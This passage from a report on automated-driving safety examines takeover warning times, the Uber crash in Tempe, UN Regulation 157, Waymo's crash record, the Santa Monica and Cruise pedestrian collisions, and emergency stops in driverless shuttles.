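warning time = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left to steer, brake and stabilise the car after the driver's first input. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds. Together, that is a warning of nearly nine seconds, most of it after the driver has touched the controls.

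The six-second average is less certain than it looks, because in eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that tests only four and seven seconds can't show whether ten would be better, so the average partly reflects which times the experimenters chose to test. Still, the evidence generally favours more time. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, also found that earlier requests to take over enable safer responses to conflicts.

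Liang and colleagues conclude that longer warnings improve takeovers up to a point, but unnecessarily long ones make them worse, because a driver who sees no reason for the request may treat it as a false alarm. They favour adapting the warning to the driver and the situation. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that alerts adapted to the driver's mental state improve takeovers. Adapting the warning is difficult because the car has to predict how long a driver will take before it knows how they will respond.

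Another approach is to hand over the driving gradually. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator. Drivers either took full control at once or shared it equally with the machine. The vehicle ahead braked hard either one second after the takeover request or at the same moment. In the more urgent case, 26 drivers kept a larger safety margin with shared control, measured by the shortest time to collision, but several crashed. Drivers generally braked later when the machine was helping.

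The machine's half of the input came from a recording of an experienced driver, so it stayed good even in the sensor-failure scenario. A real system that has just lost a sensor may provide less reliable input. Gradual handover is therefore more promising for a planned exit than for a sudden fault.

### How both safeguards failed in Tempe

All of these experiments assume that someone or something notices the problem. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, neither an automated driving system nor its safety operator responded in time, and a pedestrian died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

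The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. At 9:58 in the evening, on a dry road with street lighting, it struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
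| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any braking |
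| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. It then treated her as stationary or assumed she would move along the lane as a vehicle or bicycle normally does. The system never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's safety operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

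Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the system didn't tell the operator that the pause had begun. If the system still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits after the pause, it would slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

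The braking limits probably mattered as much as the pause. Based on the speeds the NTSB recorded, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up only slowly. Even without the pause, braking within those limits would have reduced the speed at impact by less than 10 mph.

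The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo had also designed the system to respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that limit 1.5 seconds before impact. The simulation supports leaving AEB on, but it doesn't establish that the woman would have lived.

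The safety operator was supposed to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, but she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her phone's account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

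The operator could have seen the pedestrian when the system first detected her, about 107 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 28 metres to stop, so the operator could have taken almost four seconds to respond and still stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. In the simulation, Volvo's collision warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. If she had responded as quickly as she did the first time, she would have taken control about half a second too late, although seeing a person ahead might have made her act faster.

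The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about complacency. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators in the autumn of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its occasional video checks found 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Bainbridge had described the risk 35 years earlier, and these checks gave Uber its own evidence of it. Uber still kept its system from braking in an emergency because a person was supposed to be watching.

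Uber later made the changes that this suggests. It left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging, but a crash the engineers already know in detail is an easier test than a new one.

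### How the UN rule divides the task on motorways

In a Level 3 car, nobody has to watch the road while the system drives. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes.

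The United Nations rule requires the driver to stay belted in the seat, and the system must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements. When the system asks the driver to take over, the car must also shut off any built-in display the driver is using for something else. This doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand, and holding a device was among the things that slowed takeovers most in the experiments.

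If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system waits at least ten seconds from the start of the request before beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and switches on the hazard lights. At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at that rate stops about 19 seconds and 520 metres after the request. For a planned event such as the end of the motorway, the system has to make the request early enough for the car to stop beforehand. After a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

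Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in the experiments, but the slowest unhurried takeovers took longer. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the fallback for these slower drivers and for anyone who has fallen asleep or become ill, though stopping in a motorway lane endangers the vehicles behind.

A sudden danger of collision doesn't leave ten seconds for a driver to take over, so the rule requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre by itself, with full braking if necessary. It may also swerve. Under the original version, when another vehicle cut in, the system had to avoid a collision if braking at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay would prevent it. Almost none of the drivers in the takeover studies could have responded that quickly. Bainbridge similarly thought that machines should handle failures that develop within seconds.

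The driver can still take over at any point by steering or by braking harder than the system. The steering must be forceful and sustained enough to show that it is deliberate. Pressing the accelerator may also override the system's control of speed. But the system may reduce or suppress the effect of any of these inputs if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. This exception would help a driver who wakes suddenly and pulls the wheel towards a lorry, but a false detection could briefly prevent the driver from correcting the system.

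Few carmakers have sold such systems. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024, both as options on expensive saloons. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. Approval under the rule doesn't oblige a manufacturer to keep selling a system, so it is unclear which approved systems buyers can still order in late 2026. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that Great Britain has a separate official list of vehicles that count as self-driving.

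### What attentive supervisors can prevent

Tempe is one crash, and there is a reasonable case that human supervision usually works. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements, occasions when an automated test vehicle stopped driving itself. People initiated about 120,000 of these, or three-quarters. So in most cases, a person took over before the system prompted them to. That person may well have been watching a problem develop for several seconds, unlike someone who looks up from a newspaper when an alarm sounds.

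Supervisors also seem to respond quickly when they have to take over. Liang and colleagues cite data on 1,143 takeovers in test cars from four manufacturers, with each manufacturer's average takeover time falling between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over from Level 2 systems, which require constant supervision, compared with 2.80 seconds at higher levels. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Level 2 experiments tended to give people less time and fewer distractions.

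Disengagement counts are much weaker evidence that supervisors prevent crashes. A safety operator may take over because the car is hesitating at a junction or roadworks lie ahead, but the automated driving system might have handled either without help. Companies also differ in what they test and how cautious they tell their operators to be, so a careful company could report more disengagements than a careless one with a worse vehicle. The counts also leave out cases like Tempe, where the operator should have intervened and did not.

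After taking over one of Uber's vehicles, the operator could press one icon if the situation had been potentially hazardous and another if it hadn't. Those records would show only what the operator believed. To estimate how many crashes supervisors prevent, a company would have to simulate what the vehicle would have done if nobody had intervened, and publish the results for every takeover.

Intervening can also cause a crash. NTSB lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. In another, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and steered into a parked car. Hitting the parked car may have been much better than hitting the oncoming vehicle, but in a tally of crashes it would count against the operator.

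The evidence supports human supervision as an additional safeguard when the person is trained, is watching the road and has several seconds to act. The evidence is much weaker for relying on the owner of an ordinary car, who has no employer checking where they look and may have driven for months without needing to intervene. In both cases, automatic emergency braking should stay on because it doesn't depend on the person's attention.

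### How much warning is enough

For a driver who is awake and in the seat but not watching the road, about ten seconds of warning is a reasonable minimum. This is slightly more than the takeover time and buffer that Liang and colleagues calculated, and it matches the UN rule. Where the car can foresee the handover, as at a motorway exit, 20 to 30 seconds would have been long enough for nearly everyone in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, and a progress signal could help keep an early request from looking like a false alarm. Some drivers will not respond however long the warning is, so the car also needs to be able to stop safely without them.

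Someone who has been doing something else can't take over reliably enough with less than about five seconds' warning for this to be the main protection. Many would touch the controls in time, but few would have long to understand the situation and correct a mistake. An attentive safety operator can sometimes take over with less warning because they have been following the traffic. But if the system doesn't detect its own failure, it gives no warning, and the operator has to notice the danger independently.

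## Do driverless vehicles handle emergencies better than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Much of that difference seems to arise because the cars get into fewer emergencies. There is less evidence that they also respond better once an emergency has begun, and most of it comes from Waymo's own simulations. Other companies publish too little about their mileage to allow a comparison.

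### What Waymo's crash record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, compares how many crashes they had with how many human drivers would have over the same distance at the local average rate. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

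| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Any injury, pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Any injury, cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |

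The approximate counts come from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals were calculated for this report from those counts. The intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's numbers, so an error in the human benchmark could change the results in every row.

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated vehicles. The human figures, which exclude freeways, come from police records and official mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in denser areas.

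For the "any injury" rows, Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

The count of three serious crashes is less certain, because a late police report could add to it. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it has a police report recording a serious injury or a death. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%.

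The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a driverless car stopped awkwardly and two vehicles behind it collided with each other, that crash wouldn't count. The human benchmark has the same gap, but the gap matters more for a vehicle whose standard response to difficulty is to stop.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

The best outside check comes from the insurers' research institute, IIHS. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, with 222 billion miles driven by humans. To account for unreported crashes, they read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than raising the human crash figure. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

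This left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60 to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The analysis is independent in that IIHS chose the benchmark and classified the crashes, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that Waymo wrote, many of them partly redacted.

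The choice of benchmark can matter a lot. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. The second figure is based on 25 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

The two studies count different things, and their human benchmarks for San Francisco also differ widely. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is presumably geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's choice is probably fairer for its own cars, but its current injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 47% lower than even the IIHS benchmark. Waymo's rate is therefore lower under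 either benchmark, though the exact percentage depends a good deal on the method.

Another reason to be careful with the percentages is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the difference.

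The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and older cars with fewer safety systems. Comparing robotaxis with the average driver is a reasonable way to estimate what happens when they replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined the effect of newer cars using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap. There is no comparable benchmark for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

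### Why the result does not extend to other companies

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Through 2024, it counted 50 possibly reportable crashes involving automated vehicles run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and ten involving Zoox. Without reliable mileage, those counts can't show which company was safer, and no national rule requires companies to report mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crash each group has, which requires no mileage data and lets it include every company that files reports. But this method can't show how often a company's vehicles crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

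Earlier data suggest that crash rates can differ widely between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared roughly a million driverless miles by Waymo in San Francisco with three-quarters of a million by Cruise, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise. The samples are small and come from an early period, but they are a reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless vehicles in general.

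### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

There aren't yet. Waymo itself does not report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers.

The 50 million driverless miles that IIHS studied are too few to show whether Waymo's vehicles have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million. At that rate, they would have had about one over 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about a third of the time.

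Human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's fleet has driven. The difference would be statistically clear only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one. Even if they were half as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, the chance of a count that low would be only about one in five. For an 80% chance of detecting a halving, the fleet would need to drive around 1.1 billion miles, four times its present total.

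That may not take long. The fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it is now adding roughly 200 million a year. At a constant pace, it would reach 1.1 billion in a little over four years. Until then, the large fall in serious injuries is encouraging indirect evidence but not proof, because fatal crashes differ from those that injure people, often involving higher speeds.

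### Fewer emergencies, or better responses?

A vehicle's crash rate depends on both how often it gets into emergencies and how well it responds to them. A car that drives slowly and never runs a red light could have a very low crash rate even if its emergency responses are mediocre.

IIHS's reading of the 64 crashes suggests that avoiding emergencies matters a great deal. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten. As a rough illustration, suppose human drivers are the main contributors in half of their own crashes:

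| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly caused by this driver | 2.03 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Mainly caused by someone else | 2.03 | 1.08 | 47% |

On this assumption, about two-thirds of the total reduction comes from Waymo's cars not causing crashes. The remaining third could come from faster braking, but also from lower speeds, larger gaps or routes that avoid difficult junctions. In 28 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was standing still, so its reaction speed had little effect on the outcome.

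Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were. The interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the improvement is uncertain, but a large increase is unlikely. This eases the worry that machines that brake early will often brake for nothing, which should lead other drivers to run into them more. The cars' rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% lower, based on only two crashes. At least in this fleet, being good at avoiding the vehicle ahead doesn't seem to have caused many more collisions from behind.

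To isolate how well the car responds, researchers have to put it and a human driver into the same emergency, which is possible only in simulation.

### The test against an always-attentive driver

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, ran such a test at Waymo. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software. In an earlier study of these crashes, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, simply because it didn't repeat that driver's mistake, such as running a red light. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82%.

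The newer study focuses on 16 cases in which someone else did something unexpected and Waymo's simulated car had to brake or swerve urgently. It leaves out cars hit from behind, since they could have done little to avoid the collision. The researchers reran each case with NIEON, the attentive-driver model described earlier.

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
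| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The model failed to avoid six collisions but made five of them less severe. It did not do better than Waymo's software in any case. The software avoided two more of the 16 collisions than the model did, a small difference that could easily change with another set of crashes. Waymo's advantage is clearer for injuries, where 7% of the risk remained with its software and 16% with the model.

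The model is in some ways a higher standard than real human driving. It is always attentive, which Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge no real person is, and many of the drivers in the original crashes were impaired. It also starts each emergency at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefits from any caution in the software's earlier driving. This is deliberate, so that any difference in the result comes from the response alone.

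But Waymo built both the driving system and the model of a human driver it was compared with, and it can adjust how hard that model is to beat. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing one number in the model's response-time formula has much the same effect as choosing a group of human drivers who react faster or slower. To judge the result fairly, readers would need to know how far that number could change before the model did as well as Waymo's system. The main results also date from 2022, so they describe software that is several years old.

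The choice of crashes is a bigger limitation. All 16 began as crashes that real drivers failed to avoid, so the set includes emergencies that people handle badly but none that people handle easily and software might misread. Uber's system misread one of that second kind in Tempe, and a test built only from human failures can't show how often that happens. Crash records from public roads can, and Waymo's is reassuring, but they don't separate how a vehicle responds to emergencies from everything else that affects its safety.

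### The child in Santa Monica

This technical distinction became a public dispute after a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 that morning, an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its right front corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

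The car had been travelling at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the car would have started braking about a quarter of a second earlier than the human driver. That advantage is believable, given what is known about human and machine delays.

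One objection is that a careful driver would have been going more slowly in the first place. It was drop-off time, and children might have emerged from behind the line of cars blocking the view. When NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days after the collision, it asked whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

Waymo's comparison doesn't answer the objection. If Waymo used its attentive-driver model here as it did in the Chandler study, the modeled driver was also going 17 mph when the girl appeared. The model shows the benefit of faster braking at that speed, but not whether the speed was right.

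Simple mechanics suggest that a small difference in speed would have mattered a lot. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car doing 15 mph starts with only 15² = 225, so it would have stopped before reaching her if it had begun braking at the same point:

| Speed when she appeared | Waymo's car | Attentive driver |
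|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Under 6 mph (Waymo's figure) | 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | About 11 mph |
| 9 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The last two rows are slightly pessimistic, because a slower car also covers less ground before it starts to brake. They depend on her having appeared when the car was the same distance away, and on Waymo's speeds, which NTSB has not confirmed. On these figures, Waymo's car would have avoided her if it had been going two miles per hour slower, while a human driver would have had to be going much slower. Waymo can therefore be right that its car responded better than a person would have, even if its critics are right that it should have been going more slowly.

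NTSB's account, published in March, doesn't give an impact speed or a probable cause. NHTSA had initially described the SUV as double-parked, but NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. This slightly weakens the case against the car, since queues at stop signs are common and most don't have children stepping out of them. But the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school door, so its operator almost certainly knew where it was.

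A better test may now be possible. In June, Waymo (2026) announced a newer reference model, developed with Delft University of Technology, that can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and slows down before any conflict begins. Applying it to the car's approach in Santa Monica would give an estimate of the speed a careful driver would have chosen. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could try this, though they would need the car's recordings to do it well.

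### What the Cruise car did after it had braked

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging likely injured her further. Cruise recalled its software the following month, explaining that the system had mistaken the impact for a side collision and pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

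The car had a fraction of a second to act when the woman landed in front of it, and a person would probably have braked later. Once the car had stopped, pulling over was hardly urgent, because waiting another minute in the city street would only have held up some traffic. A human driver who had just hit someone would almost certainly have known it, and would have got out to look before moving.

Pulling over is a standard minimal risk manoeuvre and normally sensible. Here it was harmful because the car had misidentified what it hit and nothing required it to check. Faster reflexes would not have helped. Most crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either, because they record each crash once, by its worst injury. If a car hits a pedestrian and seriously injures her, the entry is the same whether the car then stays still or drags her down the road.

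The order of events was different in Santa Monica. The car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. According to the NTSB, a Waymo employee in Michigan contacted the emergency services and only later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. NHTSA is examining that response too and may find fault with it. But the decision to move was separate from the decision to brake, and a person had time to take part in it.

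This suggests that after any collision that may have involved a person, a driverless vehicle should stay where it is until someone has established that it is safe to move. There would have to be exceptions, for example if the car has stopped on a railway crossing or is on fire. The person checking would need a camera view of the ground around and beneath the car, because a remote employee who sees only the road ahead could approve the same mistake.

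## What have emergency stops done in driverless shuttles?

Published accounts of shuttle trials describe at least three passengers injured by sudden automatic stops, and no case in which pressing an emergency stop button clearly prevented a crash. These shuttles usually travel no faster than a bicycle, so they can stop within a few metres. But many passengers ride without a seat belt, and some stand, so they keep moving when the shuttle stops.

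### How a shuttle drives and stops

The Arma, a small electric bus made by the French company Navya, is a typical driverless shuttle. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019) describes one with 11 seats and standing room for four. It had no steering wheel or pedals, and could drive itself only along a route mapped in advance. Laser scanners searched for obstacles, and the shuttle stopped three metres from anything in its path. It couldn't steer around an obstacle, so a parked van would block it until the van moved or a person took over.

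The safety operator, whom shuttle companies often call an attendant or conductor, steered with a hand-held controller that could also sound the horn, open the doors and apply the emergency brake. Letting go of its main button also applied this brake, so the shuttle would stop if the operator dropped the controller.

There were also two emergency stop buttons on the wall opposite the doors. Pressing either one turned off the motor, applied three types of brake and switched on the hazard lights.

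A shuttle can stop suddenly because a person presses a button or because its own systems detect a problem. Companies often call both an emergency stop. In Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (2020), the French manufacturer EasyMile describes an automatic stop by saying that its shuttle "made an emergency stop as it is programmed to do for safety".

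### How the button reaches the brakes

*A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development* (Strauß, Pinke and colleagues, 2023) explains how the supplier Continental wired a prototype based on an EasyMile shuttle. One computer detected objects, predicted their movements and planned the route. Two electronic control units read the emergency buttons, so a button should still work if the planning computer freezes or makes a dangerous decision. The safety operator's commands overruled all others.

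The button circuit normally carried 8 volts, and the shuttle stopped if this fell below 5 or rose above 11. A broken wire would drop the voltage to zero, while a short circuit to the shuttle's 12-volt supply would raise it above the limit. Either fault would stop the shuttle, so passengers would not be left with a button that had failed unnoticed. But a loose connector could also stop the shuttle needlessly.

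An automatic stop and the button are useful against different failures, because the automatic stop relies on the shuttle's sensors and electronics to detect a problem and the button relies on a person. An operator may see a cyclist that the sensors have missed, but is too slow to deal with a sudden steering fault. Strauß and colleagues calculate that such a fault could move the shuttle 1.5 metres sideways in 0.7 seconds. The jolt could also prevent a standing operator from reaching the button. Continental therefore let the circuits that monitor the steering trigger a full stop by themselves.

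Less urgent faults led to gentler stops. The prototype braked moderately if one of its two main batteries failed, and softly if someone pressed the emergency door release while it was moving.

The backup brakes had to be stronger than the main ones, because the shuttle keeps moving while it detects that the main brakes have failed. At 20 km/h, a shuttle braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 4.4 metres to stop. If detecting a brake failure takes a quarter of a second, the shuttle has three metres left and must brake at about 5 m/s². Strauß and colleagues give these two rates as an example of what the main and backup brakes should provide.

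### A fall at 7.1 mph in Columbus

An automatic stop in Columbus, Ohio, on 20 February 2020 led NHTSA to suspend EasyMile's passenger services across the country. Two of the company's shuttles had begun serving the Linden neighbourhood earlier that month. One shuttle was travelling at 7.1 mph when it stopped suddenly. One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention.

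Smart Columbus' *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024), an account by the city's transport technology programme, attributes the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. The deviation broke a rule in what EasyMile calls the safety chain, the conditions the shuttle must meet to keep moving. The brakes worked as designed, but stopping for this small fault injured a passenger.

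A simple calculation suggests that full braking is rarely necessary for a steering fault at that speed. The table shows how far the shuttle would move sideways before stopping if the steering suddenly jammed and it turned in a circle with a five-metre radius, which is much worse than a slight deviation. The distances ignore the time needed to detect the fault.

| Braking | Sideways movement from 7.1 mph | Sideways movement from 20 km/h (12.4 mph) |
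|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.3 m | 2.4 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0.1 m | 0.9 m |

At 7.1 mph (11.4 km/h), harder braking shortens the stopping distance by about 20 centimetres. At 20 km/h the difference is a metre and a half, which could keep the shuttle out of the oncoming lane. A rule that adjusted braking to speed could therefore protect passengers at low speed without giving up much safety. Smart Columbus gives the shuttle's speed but not how hard it braked, so it is unclear how much gentler this stop could have been.

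NHTSA's suspension on 25 February covered 16 shuttles in ten states. In Columbus, notices at the stops advised passengers to hold on and the supervisor on board reminded them, but this didn't prevent the fall. Digital Trends' *Self-driving shuttle services halted after sudden stop causes injury* mentions a similar incident the year before, during an EasyMile trial in Utah, after which an elderly man needed treatment.

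NHTSA approved EasyMile's plan for resuming service in May 2020. The plan had six parts:

- an audio warning that the shuttle can stop suddenly
- more signs
- more safety training for operators
- an alternative manual remote control for operators
- monitoring of operators' performance
- seat belts in every shuttle

According to *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people*, an Associated Press report carried by Fox Business, the precautions also included a software update to prevent the conditions that had caused the Columbus stop. Passengers were no longer allowed to stand. EasyMile had relaxed some rules in the safety chain, within its established safety limits, to make sudden stops less frequent. In May, Smart Columbus (2020) said such adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them.

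Seat belts and the ban on standing were probably the changes that helped passengers most, because they work whatever the reason for the stop. Signs and announcements help less, since a passenger who knows the shuttle may stop suddenly still doesn't know when.

### A stopped shuttle in Las Vegas

In Las Vegas, the problem was that the shuttle stopped and stayed where it was. On 8 November 2017, its first day carrying the public, a Navya shuttle with seven passengers and an attendant approached a delivery truck reversing into an alley. The shuttle detected the truck 45 metres away and began to slow at 30 metres. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution when the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at about half a mile per hour.

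The truck kept reversing. The attendant and passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck it, causing minor damage but no injuries.

The emergency stop made almost no difference to the shuttle's braking, because the shuttle was already within ten centimetres of its programmed stopping point. The stop may have slowed an escape, since it turned off the motor and applied the brakes. The attendant needed a horn or a way to move backwards. The hand-held controller had both, but it was in a closed storage space at one end of the shuttle.

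The attendant might have avoided the collision by reversing, with the controller in his hand and a clear road behind. A shuttle reversing with a gentle acceleration of 0.5 m/s² covers three metres in about three and a half seconds. But he told investigators that he'd had very little time, and that manual mode was not intended for emergencies. Keolis, the operating company, confirmed that this was its policy on manual mode, although it had told NHTSA before the trial that its attendants would be in a position to take control if needed.

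The NTSB named the truck driver's actions as the probable cause, including his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away for him to finish reversing. It also found that the attendant's inability to take manual control contributed. Keolis then required attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available.

A shuttle's automatic stop is based on the assumption that standing still is safe. This is usually true when the obstacle is a pedestrian or a parked car, but much less so when a larger vehicle is reversing towards the shuttle. An emergency stop button can't help in that situation.

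### Who was driving in Tokyo and Whitby?

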